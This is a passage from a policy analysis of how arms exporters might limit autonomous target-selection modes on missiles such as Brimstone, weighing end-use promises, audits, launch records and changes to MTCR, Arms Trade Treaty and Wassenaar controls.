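Competition makes the seller's refusal less effective, because a buyer that wants an autonomous mode may find another supplier. The mid-2022 count of nearly 24 states making loitering munitions is probably too low now. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a chapter in its 2026 yearbook, reports that states are producing and exporting missiles and armed drones at much higher rates than before. Still, few producers can offer a close substitute for Brimstone, so its makers have more power to insist on limits than the seller of a simple drone.

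Exporters could also leave the mode in place and restrict its use by agreement. Under the MTCR guidelines, if a transfer could contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction, the exporting government must obtain assurances that the buyer will not change the item or its use without consent. A missile seller could require similar promises, for example that crews will never use autonomous search in populated areas or alter the target library. The Arms Trade Treaty would allow an exporter to treat such a promise as a way to reduce risk.

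A buyer can be held to promises about how it uses weapons when it needs more of them and a breach would be obvious. Ukraine largely observed American limits on firing long-range missiles into Russia until Washington relaxed them in November 2024. But anyone could see where those missiles landed, whereas the impact of a Brimstone does not show whether a person or the missile selected the vehicle, so a buyer could break its promise without the seller finding out. Even if the seller did find out, the Arms Trade Treaty only encourages it to reassess the licence. The seller could stop supplying parts and updates, but missiles the buyer already had might work for years.

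The seller would also have to explain why its own forces kept the mode. The obvious answer is that it trusts its own commanders to use small search areas and good information, which a buyer may find insulting. Applying the same conditions to both sides would be easier to defend, but the seller might then have to give up attacks like the salvo near Sebha.

Inspection could make a promise more credible. Britain carried out three compliance audits connected with BAE Systems' open licences for Saudi Arabia, according to another answer on Parallel Parliament. Such audits mainly check whether the exporter has followed its licence. Inspectors could count the missiles left in a storeroom to work out how many the buyer had fired, but to find out how a foreign crew used them, including in which mode, they would need access to the buyer's software and launch records.

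The munition usually destroys itself and any record it carries, so the launcher would need to keep a protected copy of the settings. For Brimstone, this copy could include the mode, the search limits and the time of launch, but it would not show what the crew knew about the area. The buyer would have good reasons to keep it secret, because an enemy that obtained the target library might learn how to avoid attack, and launch records could reveal where units had been. The seller may not press for access if a finding of misuse would endanger the next contract.

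Some proposals would instead change the international lists. Chertoff (2018), in *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation*, calls for controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, mainly to keep these weapons from armed groups. SIPRI suggests clearer guidance on AI software, possible new list entries, and wider controls on military uses in high-risk destinations. Such changes could help with software and training data that governments now treat inconsistently. They would have less effect on complete missiles, which already need a licence, unless officials also had new grounds for refusing one.

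Wassenaar decisions require consensus, and Russia participates, but China and Israel do not. SIPRI reports that the export control regimes made modest updates to their lists in 2025 despite the war in Ukraine, so agreement on a narrow technical entry is conceivable. An entry based on target selection would be much harder, since Russia opposes new limits on autonomous weapons and officials would have to verify a function that they cannot see from the outside. A group of willing exporters could act sooner by asking on their own licence forms whether the munition can select a target that no person has chosen and, if so, who can turn that ability on.
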